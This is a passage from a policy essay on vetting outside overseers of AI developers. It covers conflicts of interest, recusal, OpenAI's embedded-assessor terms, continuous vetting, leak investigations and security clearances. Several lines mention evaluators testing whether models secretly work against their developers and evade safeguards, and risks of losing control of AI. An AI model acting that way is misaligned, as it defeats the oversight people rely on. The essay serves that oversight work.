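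The other measure would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. It matters whether the ban covers individuals or whole organisations. A ban on individuals is easy to defend, because nobody needs to work inside two developers at once. A ban on organisations would have stopped METR from taking on assessments at OpenAI in November while its staff were working inside Anthropic, so no such ban seems to be in force for METR. Anthropic says in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that Accenture will also do similar work for other developers.

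An organisation-wide ban on working for rival developers would protect secrets but make evaluators less independent. An evaluator that earns equal amounts from four developers would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one of them. If the rules allowed it only one client, offending that client could put it out of business. An unpaid evaluator faces the same risk if it needs access to do its work. An evaluator with other clients can more easily refuse to give a verdict when it thinks it has too little evidence. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in the same period it was also assessing OpenAI's models.

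Studying several developers also helps evaluators interpret failures. A team that has studied only one can't easily tell whether a failure is peculiar to that company's training or common to all large models. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so assigning each to a single developer would leave very few people able to make the comparison.

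Large accounting firms audit competing companies by using separate teams and keeping client files apart. An AI evaluator could do the same, with a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between teams. The period should depend on how long the information stays useful, so it might be a few weeks for someone who saw only a list of unpatched weaknesses and a year for someone who saw an unreleased training method.

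Even if an evaluation organisation assigns separate teams to rival developers, the teams still need a common boss, and in a small organisation the person who reviews both reports may learn more about the two developers than anyone on either team. That reviewer may never visit either company, so a developer that vets only visitors would miss her. The developer should ask who will read its evaluators' drafts, check those people as carefully as it checks the evaluators, and have the teams remove technical details from drafts sent to anyone who also reads drafts about a rival.

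## Deciding whom to admit, on what conditions, and who decides

Suppose the developer checks the person who reads both teams' drafts and finds that her husband works for the rival. It could refuse to let her read anything, or ask the evaluation firm to give the technical sections to someone else. *Adjudication* means weighing what the checks found to decide whether to grant access and on what conditions. A good decision depends on what the tie could lead her to do and how much of her job she could still do under each condition.

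### The range of decisions

A company has at least seven options, and it can combine them. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, though the order might differ for some people, such as someone who has to sell investments worth half their savings.

| Decision | When it works | When it leaves the role empty |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The checks found nothing that could plausibly cause a leak or a biased judgment | Never |
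| Admit and disclose the tie publicly | The tie is modest and readers can allow for it | The person can't make the tie public, for example because of a confidentiality agreement |
| Recuse | The tie affects a few matters that everyone can identify in advance | The tie affects most of what the person would decide |
| Require divestment | Money is the only problem and the person can sell | No one will buy the shares, or investing is the person's profession |
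| Narrow the access | The risk comes from particular documents or systems | The person can't reach a conclusion without them |
| Impose a cooling-off period | The risk fades with time | The work will be over before the period ends |
| Refuse | The person lied about something important, or nothing milder would control a serious risk | Always, until someone else takes the role |

Public disclosure is the least burdensome option, but it leaves readers to work out how much a tie mattered. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. One question on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there, yet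 METR could truthfully answer no. METR disclosed the talks, but a reader can't tell which judgments that evaluator influenced. Recusing the evaluator until the talks ended would have removed the doubt.

A company must disclose some financial ties when it sells shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to do. US securities rules require its prospectus to list any dealings with the company worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, large shareholder or close relative of any of them has a material interest. The company must also explain how it approves such dealings. These rules would reveal a director's large consulting contract, but they don't cover advisers or embedded evaluators.

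Recusal can be partial. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects, according to Bak-Coleman. A safety committee could do the same with a director who has ties to the company itself, and keep the benefit of her expertise. A director with ties to a rival would have to leave the room during the discussion as well, because she would otherwise learn the company's secrets.

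### Christiano, Matheny and Hoffman

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he also advises the US government on technology and attends meetings of OpenAI's commercial board as a non-voting observer. The obvious condition is that he take no part in the government's dealings with OpenAI. If he counts as a federal employee, even a part-time one, section 208 probably already requires this, since it also covers the financial interests of any organisation an official serves as a director.

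That recusal would stop him from favouring OpenAI in government, but he could still learn about OpenAI's rivals there. If his government work included unpublished tests of Anthropic's or Google's models, he would know the results when he discussed OpenAI's next release. He would need to stay away from those tests as well, which would leave few frontier models he could advise the government on.

Christiano has resolved a similar conflict before by leaving. He was one of the five original members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the government body that tests frontier models. Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research organisation RAND, had left the Trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

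Recusal would have suited neither of them. The Trust oversees only Anthropic, so a member who stood aside from everything that affected the company would have had nothing to do. Matheny could have stood aside from RAND's AI work instead, but AI is one of RAND's main subjects, and as chief executive he could hardly ignore it. Their departures avoided the conflicts but left the Trust with three members until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025.

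Reid Hoffman, an investor who co-founded LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts with the AI companies that he and his venture capital firm, Greylock, were backing. He had also co-founded a rival developer, Inflection AI, the year before. Selling his stakes would hardly have helped, because his job was investing in technology companies and each new deal could have created another conflict. Two more directors left that year, and the board had shrunk from nine members to six by the time it dismissed Sam Altman in November.

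All three men apparently left by choice, and early enough to avoid a public dispute. A company can't count on that, so it should agree with each overseer at the start which new jobs or investments would require recusal and which would require resignation.

Time can resolve some conflicts without any of this. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so at least four and a half years passed before he returned to oversee it. The journal PNAS asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months, so under its rule he wouldn't have had to declare the job. AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period. Bak-Coleman points out that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and that his old job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

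Disclosure would have been right in that case, but a four-year ban would be far too long. Former employees know where a developer's problems are, and much of that knowledge will be out of date in four years. Barring them from overseeing systems they helped to build would be enough.

### OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its terms for working with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls these arrangements pilots. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, which thezvi quotes at length, and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

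| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
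| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with a further eight planned for early 2027. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns |

OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, which doesn't specify which of the four assessors this applies to. OpenAI also chooses which of its employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it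 won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. An employee who approached Apollo with something awkward to report would therefore have to accept that OpenAI would hear about it.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. It may also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo can describe the effect of a redaction because it has seen the redacted information, but it can't do the same for a document it was never shown.

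OpenAI says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. Besides access, the protocols cover dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A spokesperson told NPR that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In September, OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors, which include giving OpenAI time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

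Critics reply that Altman had already promised better, employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another former OpenAI researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all.

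OpenAI had recently fired both men, along with a third safety researcher. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The two men may resent OpenAI, but they saw the negotiations first-hand, and their complaint about access matches the published terms. The dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking freely to an assessor.

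In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because problems like the Hugging Face incident arise long before a model reaches the final version that outsiders usually test. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted narrower access in the pilot, which it called a first step.

OpenAI's security argument best supports its approval of individual assessors. They may see source code and unreleased models, and a sensible company would not give a stranger that access merely because a respected nonprofit employs them. The lack of a standard is a weaker argument, because it explains why terms differ between assessors but not why OpenAI should have the final decision about people who will judge its work.

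Some ties are hard to remove. Bak-Coleman notes, for example, that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't make clear whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control, but if it does hold shares, Goodfire can't simply make it sell them. Bias may matter little when the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but a rival would want to see OpenAI's training runs. Disclosing the stake and barring Goodfire from sharing anything about the work with its investors would deal with most of the problem.

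### When vetting becomes a veto

A company that can reject overseers on security grounds can reject its critics by calling them security risks. Outsiders won't see the evidence, and the rejected person may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. The company can also keep critics out without rejecting them, by letting the checks run past the date of the test or offering so little access that they withdraw.

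A critic's own organisation may exclude them before the developer has a chance to. If METR or Apollo knew that a developer had to approve each name, it might leave its most combative researcher off the list to avoid a quarrel. There would then be no refusal to count or appeal.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence against the fear that OpenAI wants only overseers who flatter it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Few companies would welcome a director who publishes such estimates. But he also says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and the board already knew him as a former employee. The appointment of one critic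 is also weak evidence about people who were not admitted.

Taking away the company's power to refuse candidates would be a poor solution. If an evaluator leaks model weights, the evaluation organisation may lose a contract, but the developer loses control of the weights and the public is put in danger. The developer may also know something about a candidate that the organisation doesn't, such as a past attempt to copy files from the developer's systems.

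The rules should make it harder for a company to abuse its power to refuse an evaluator. The company could object only on grounds it had listed in advance, and it would have to give evidence. Someone else would decide whether the evidence was good enough. After a refusal, the evaluator's organisation should choose the replacement, because if the company chose, it could use even an honest refusal to put a friendlier person on the team.

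Publicizing rejections would help too. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. If contracts extended that right to staffing, an evaluator could report, without giving names, that it had nominated eight people and the developer had rejected two, so readers would know to examine the result more carefully.

### Who should decide

| Decider | Main advantage | Main weakness |
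|---|---|---|
| Management | Knows the systems and can act within a day | The overseers will judge its work |
| A board committee | Has authority over management | Relies on management for information, and shares responsibility for the company's reputation |
| The overseer's own organisation | Knows its staff and has its own reputation to protect | Wants to keep its access, and may be reluctant to investigate colleagues |
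| An outside vetting body | Has no stake in what the overseer concludes | May want to please whoever pays it |
| A public authority | May be able to consult intelligence files | Can be slow, and may want to exclude the government's own critics |

Management can act fastest, so it should be able to suspend someone's access for a few days if it finds evidence of a leak. But it is also the least independent option, and an executive whose bonus depends on a release date shouldn't decide who tests the model.

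Evaluators' own organisations are better placed to handle conflicts of interest because they know who is friends with whom and who is looking for a job. But AEF-1 shows the limits of relying on them alone. It bars the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator but, as Bak-Coleman points out, does not bar the developer's competitor from having such control. An organisation that writes its own rules may miss such gaps and has little reason to look for them.

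An outside vetting body could decide the security questions. It would receive the screening firm's findings, interview the candidate and send the developer only a decision and any conditions. The developer would never see the candidate's debts or family details, so it couldn't use them against her later. If one developer provided all of the body's income, the body would have a reason to reject candidates that developer disliked. Paying the body from a shared fund and appointing its members for fixed terms would weaken that incentive.

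A public authority would need its own conflict-of-interest rules. If the government asked its technology advisers to help decide who could oversee AI companies, Christiano would have to stand aside from cases involving OpenAI, and probably those involving its rivals.

Trustees and directors need a different arrangement because they oversee management. Members of Anthropic's Trust elect their successors, so the firm that screens a candidate should report to them, not to the chief executive, and the candidate shouldn't have to disclose anything to executives she may later help to replace. The same applies when a board chooses a director.

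The most workable way to divide decisions about embedded evaluators is to give each one to whoever has the right knowledge and the least to gain. The evaluation organisation nominates people and handles their conflicts of interest under published rules. The outside body decides whether each nominee is a security risk. Management can submit evidence to either, and a board committee makes sure management carries out their decisions. A small developer with two advisers might find a standing outside body excessive and could instead hire a retired judge or security official for each disputed case.

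### Safeguards

A company should publish its general grounds for refusal, such as an undisclosed payment or a past breach of confidentiality, before it knows who the candidates are. The published criteria should also list what can't count against a candidate, including critical articles, support for regulation and lawful reports of wrongdoing to a public authority. The company can keep its detailed search methods private.

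A refused candidate should get a reason specific enough to dispute, not just "security concerns". For example, if she is told that she did not declare a paid post at a named laboratory in 2025, she can produce a letter proving that she turned the post down. If the full reason would expose a confidential source, the decision-maker can give her a summary and let the person who hears her appeal see the rest.

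Evaluators often get so little notice of a test that taking a month to decide whether to admit them amounts to a refusal. A deadline of five working days after the checks finish would be tight but possible. Missing it needs to have a consequence, because otherwise the company loses nothing by delaying. If the deadline passes without a decision, the evaluator could start under supervision on a company computer, or the case could go straight to appeal.

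The person who hears the appeal must not have made the first decision, and neither side should employ them. US nuclear plants already have to offer a review to workers they deny access. For a short test, the appeal might be an hour-long call with a ruling the next day.

Published counts of refusals can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, if the numbers are large enough. Suppose a developer considers six people in a year, two of them known critics, and refuses only one, a critic. Choosing one person at random would mean refusing a critic a third of the time, so the refusal is poor evidence of bias.

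Now suppose several developers pool their figures and find that they considered 24 people, including eight critics, and refused five, including four critics. If refusals were random, at least four critics would be refused only about 3% of the time. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as more of the critics having recently worked for rivals, so an independent reviewer should read the five files. The counts should include people who withdrew, cases that ran past the deadline, and names that a company informally asked an evaluator to drop. Otherwise, a company could exclude whomever it liked and still report no refusals.

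### A worked decision

In an invented example, an evaluation nonprofit wants to place Judith Amsel, a security researcher, at a developer for eight weeks to test an unreleased model, which is tier 3 work. The nonprofit decides on her conflicts of interest, an outside vetting body decides on security, and they put both decisions in a single record.

| Finding | Evidence and her answer | Decision and reason |
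|---|---|---|
| She left a rival developer seven months ago, where she designed systems for monitoring AI agents | Her contract and a reference. She has sold her shares in the rival | Cooling-off period. She can't see the developer's monitoring designs until a year after she left, because she could reveal or reuse the rival's methods |
| She owns $40,000 of shares in a listed company that has invested in the developer | A brokerage statement | Divestment. She must sell before she starts, since the holding is well above $15,000 and she will see results before the market does |
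| A former housemate runs one of the developer's safety teams | She declared it on the form | Recusal and public disclosure. A colleague will assess that team's work, and the final report will mention the friendship |
| She owes $70,000 | Loan papers show that the money went into a bakery that closed. Her payments are up to date | No condition. The debt has an ordinary explanation and she did not hide it |
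| The developer's head of product objects to her because she called its last safety report "marketing" | An email to the vetting body | No condition. Criticism is not one of the listed grounds, and the objection will appear in the annual figures |

She is admitted to tier 3 with conditions. The eight weeks will end before her cooling-off period does, so the nonprofit has to find someone else to examine the monitoring system. She can still do most of the work it wanted her for, which is looking for ways around the model's safeguards. If the whole job had been to examine the monitoring system, the same finding would have amounted to a refusal, and the nonprofit would have done better to nominate someone else.

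The decision took four working days after the checks finished. Amsel has five more working days to appeal any of the conditions, and she can start on the parts nobody disputes while she waits. If she had hidden her job at the rival until someone confronted her, the vetting body would have refused her, because every other condition depends on her reporting honestly.

She receives the whole record. The developer's security team receives only the decision and the conditions, because it needs to know which folders to keep her out of but doesn't need the history of the bakery.

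## Keeping the vetting current after access begins

Judith Amsel's record describes her circumstances on the day she joined the developer's test. If her former employer offers her a job five weeks later, the developer will find out only if she reports it or somebody asks again. *Continuous vetting* means repeated or automatic checks after someone gains access. The US government can run such checks against official records for people with clearances, but a company must rely mostly on what its overseers tell it and what its own computers record.

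### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, the engineer who pitched Google's chip designs to investors in China, was hired by Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he began copying confidential files in about May 2022. By about June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China. He didn't tell Google about either. A background check in 2019 couldn't have found these ties because they didn't exist yet.

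The 2024 indictment describes how Google found out. In early December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded some files and asked him why. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found about a year of earlier uploads. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

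Ding was an employee, and most outside overseers see much less than he did. A foreign state also has less time to recruit an evaluator who stays for four months. But most overseers openly work for someone else, so an outside job isn't the obvious warning that a secret second job would have been for a Google engineer. The company therefore has to notice when overseers' ties change. Google could also search its own network, but a developer can't search the personal laptop a trustee uses to read her briefings.

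### Larry Summers at OpenAI

Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023. Two years later, lawmakers released emails showing that he had stayed friendly with Jeffrey Epstein long after Epstein pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution, according to the Associated Press' *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments* (2025). Summers said he was "deeply ashamed". He left the board two days later, according to *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (Hutchinson, 2025).

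Unlike Ding's ties, which were new, these emails were years old when Summers joined the board. A screener in 2023 could have found press reports that the two men knew each other, but not their private correspondence. A company should therefore vet an overseer again when important new documents come out, even if nothing in the person's life has changed.

Nothing public suggests that Summers leaked anything or that anyone used the friendship to pressure him. Publishing an embarrassing secret generally removes most of a blackmailer's leverage, though it damages the person's reputation. A company that reopens a case like this should say whether it is judging a security risk or its own embarrassment. OpenAI didn't have to explain this because Summers resigned, and it said only that it respected his decision. Another director might refuse to leave, so companies should decide at appointment who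 may reopen a director's case.

### What overseers should report

The evaluators' published terms barely cover changes after access begins. Apollo Research's published conflict policy includes no yearly renewal and no duty to report changes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff before the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, but it mentions no later check. A single check is reasonable for a six-week pilot, but OpenAI should check again before the follow-up in 2027.

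A conflict of interest can arise during even a short evaluation. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works for the company he is testing. During the evaluation, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus shares. A form he signed on the first day could be truthful and still omit the offer.

The deadlines below are suggestions.

| What happens | When to report it | Likely response |
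|---|---|---|
| Talks about a job with any AI developer | Before doing any more of the work | Recusal until the talks end, and longer if the person accepts |
| A new paid post, grant or honorary title | Before accepting it | Usually none, or a limit on access |
| A purchase, gift or inheritance of shares in a developer or one of its large investors | Within five working days | Sale or recusal |
| A new tie to a foreign government, or a trip that one pays for | Before accepting | A conversation, and perhaps a clean laptop |
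| Someone offers money for information or makes a threat | The same day | Help for the overseer |
| A lost device or an accidental disclosure | Immediately | Limiting the damage |

People will report these things only if honesty is usually safe. If the first adviser who mentions a suspicious approach loses her access, the next one will keep quiet. Reports should go to the outside vetting body or, if the person reporting is a trustee, to the firm that screened her for the trust. That way, executives don't build up a file on the people who oversee them.

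Each overseer should confirm or correct every answer on the original form once a year. The screening firm can repeat cheap searches at the same time, such as those of sanctions lists, which change often. Someone should keep proof of both the review and the searches. OpenAI already requires subcontractors that supply it with staff to keep evidence of their screening and show it on request, where the law allows.

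Organisations can change after they are vetted, too. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the body that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that can sell shares to investors. A developer or a reader of Apollo's reports would want to know who owns it now, even if they had checked in 2025.

A false answer on a yearly form would have given Google a simple reason to end Ding's access without first proving theft, even though the form wouldn't have made him confess. The form also helps honest people, who may not notice that an occasional favour for a foreign university has become a paid job.

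### Trading once the companies are public

Once developers sell shares to the public, an overseer who knows about a bad test result can bet against the developer itself, not just against its investors. US insider-trading law can already punish people who trade on information they agreed to keep confidential. A complete ban on trading during the work is still useful because it avoids arguments over whether a particular result was important enough to move the price. It should cover a spouse's account, options and prediction markets, and forbid tips to friends.

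The trading ban can't always end when the evaluator's report comes out. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, so its staff could still know something that investors don't after the report is out. They should wait to trade until the information is public or too old to matter.

### Limiting and recording access

Permissions often outlast the reason for them. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, former OpenAI safety researcher Jasmine Wang says she once needed access to an executive's inbox for work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it. She says OpenAI fired her for using that access. Automatic expiry would have prevented the problem. Every permission an outside overseer gets should have an end date, after which they have to ask again.

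A company can also misuse the principle of least access to withhold evidence. Transluce has a good safeguard against this. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. Google had records of Ding's uploads for more than a year before it looked for them. According to the indictment, Ding had also made the uploads harder to spot by pasting the material into a notes app and converting it to PDFs.

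Alarms based on the number of files opened would be a poor way to monitor evaluators, because an AI agent working for them can open thousands of files in an hour for legitimate reasons. Mother Jones reports that the researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The log should therefore record who started each agent and for what task, and alarms should go off when files outside the agreed scope are opened or data leaves the building.

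The same logs can reveal what an evaluator suspects, so the developer's security staff should keep the logs from the teams under evaluation and read the content of searches only after a specific alarm. For a trustee who reads on paper in a supervised room, numbered copies and a sign-in sheet are enough of a record.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were later among the critics of OpenAI's assessor agreements.

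According to Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

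OpenAI disputes this. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the three shared or which rules it says they broke. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three say they followed the working norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Both sides may be partly right, because the three could have done that and still broken a written policy that nobody had been enforcing.

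Their letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls clear rules on this a key early test of the company's response. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The November agreements partly settle this by limiting whom the assessors can talk to, but the employees who answer the assessors' questions also need to know the limits.

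The evaluator and the developer's staff should work from the same written list of what information they may share. Staff could discuss the systems under evaluation freely. They would need permission from a named manager to share anything about unreleased training methods, and the manager would have to answer within a day. They could not share customer data. If restricted information was disclosed by accident, either person could report it that day without a penalty.

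Suppose an engineer tells Amsel that the developer turned off a safeguard for nine days in March and, while explaining why, mentions an unreleased training method. Amsel can use the fact about the safeguard because the list covers it. She reports the remark about the training method and leaves it out of her notes. Without a list, a manager who disliked the finding about the safeguard could call the whole conversation a leak and fire the engineer.

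### When someone suspects a breach

Suppose details of a weakness Amsel discovered appear on a hacking forum. Management should suspend her access the same day, but tell her that this is a precaution and not a finding against her. After five working days, the suspension should lapse unless the outside vetting body extends it. Her nonprofit should be able to send a replacement, with extra time to finish the test. Otherwise management could use a false alarm to stop an evaluation it doesn't want.

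The developer should copy the logs and collect Amsel's company laptop before anyone questions her. Google's first response to Ding shows why. It accepted his explanation and his promise that he had deleted the files, and he then downloaded stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The developer should also preserve its own records, because if 40 employees could open the same list of weaknesses, Amsel's access is weak evidence that she was the source. Her notes may name staff who confided in her, so someone neutral should hold them and search them only for material relevant to the leak.

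A board committee should appoint an investigator who has no other business with the company. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but its published terms don't cover accusations of a breach. The investigator should tell Amsel in writing what information she may have leaked, when, and which rule that would have broken, and then hear her answer. She should lose her access if she leaked deliberately, though an honest mistake might call for closer supervision instead.

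The investigator must also establish who received the information. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people, including contractors, who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who posts the secret on a forum or, ordinarily, gives it to a newspaper. California's 2025 frontier AI law also protects whistleblowers, but mainly a developer's own safety staff. An overseer's contract should fill the gap by stating that no duty of confidence prevents her from lawfully reporting to a public authority, and that she can't be removed for doing so.

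### Leaving

Most outside work has a known end date, so a company can withdraw access in stages as each part finishes. On the last day it should close the overseer's accounts, collect her devices and documents, and review the logs for unusual copying in her final weeks. Evaluators may worry about handing everything back because they might need the evidence if the company later disputes their report. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee also kept the supporting evidence under seal, the evaluators could return their copies safely.

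An exit letter can state how long each category of finding must stay secret, since some stay sensitive much longer than others. Amsel might have to keep quiet about a weakness until the developer fixes it, about a training method until the developer publishes it, and about weapons-related results indefinitely. The letter shouldn't stop her from sharing her opinions of the company.

A cooling-off period before Amsel joins a rival is harder to enforce. California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking jobs, so a developer there probably can't forbid her to work for a competitor. But her nonprofit could keep her on its payroll, doing other work, until the period ends. The rival could also hire her at once and keep her away from the subject she learned about. If she heard about the training method in April and joined the rival in October, she would stay out of its training work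 until the following April. The rival has good reason to agree, since it could otherwise be sued for using stolen trade secrets.

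## Whether private vetting can replace a government clearance

Private vetting, such as interviews, reference calls and yearly forms, cannot give an overseer legal access to classified information. But a government clearance is not designed to find commercial ties to rival developers, so a company has to look for those itself even if the overseer holds the highest clearance. Most of what overseers read is neither classified nor only commercially sensitive, and for that material the choice between private vetting and a clearance is less obvious.

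### How a person gets a clearance

US clearances have three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of War, makes 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to the agency's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

To get a government clearance, people who work for private companies usually need an employer with a facility clearance, which is a government decision that the company is eligible for classified information. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company can't nominate itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for a particular contract. DCSA then examines the company's owners, including any parent companies and private equity investors, and its key managers.

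Most outside overseers would fail at this first step. A trustee who reads unclassified test summaries has no classified contract to work on, so her company can't request a clearance just to vouch for her character. An evaluator has a better chance if the developer needs her for a classified contract it holds, because a cleared company can sponsor a self-employed consultant much as it would an employee. Even at a cleared company, outside directors often don't need clearances, since the board can formally exclude most of its members from classified information.

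A sponsored applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with government records, including FBI files. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the findings under the 13 guidelines in SEAD-4.

After that, continuous vetting takes over. Automated checks of official records produce alerts, which security staff review. DCSA stopped offering most routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, rates the progress of continuous vetting and related reforms as "poor", mainly because of delays in improving the checks. The number of DCSA cases waiting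 for follow-up on an alert also tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

If officials intend to refuse a clearance to a contractor's employee, they send a statement of reasons. The employee can reply in writing, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal the result to a board. Courts rarely review the outcome. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should normally leave the merits to the executive branch.

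Only US citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can give a foreign citizen a *limited access authorisation* if the person has rare skills urgently needed for a particular contract. The authorisation goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country. It might help a British evaluator, but it would be almost useless to Lin Yue, the Chinese biologist, because the United States releases hardly any classified information to China.

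### How long it takes

DCSA presented its latest figures for contractors' employees at a meeting of government and industry representatives. As ClearanceJobs reports them, the averages are:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators wouldn't solve the problem.

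Older figures look better partly because agencies used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council still reports times this way for the whole executive branch. From January to March 2026, the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took 148 days from start to finish, against a target of 75. Even these numbers need some caution, because GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that a 2023 inspector general review of seven intelligence organisations found that several did not record their processing times accurately.

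Many people in federal vetting can start work sooner on a preliminary decision, which relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick searches. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts their share at about 80%, though only half of agencies supplied data. An evaluator with two weeks' notice of a test might still not get a preliminary decision in time.

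### The two compared

| | Private vetting | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|
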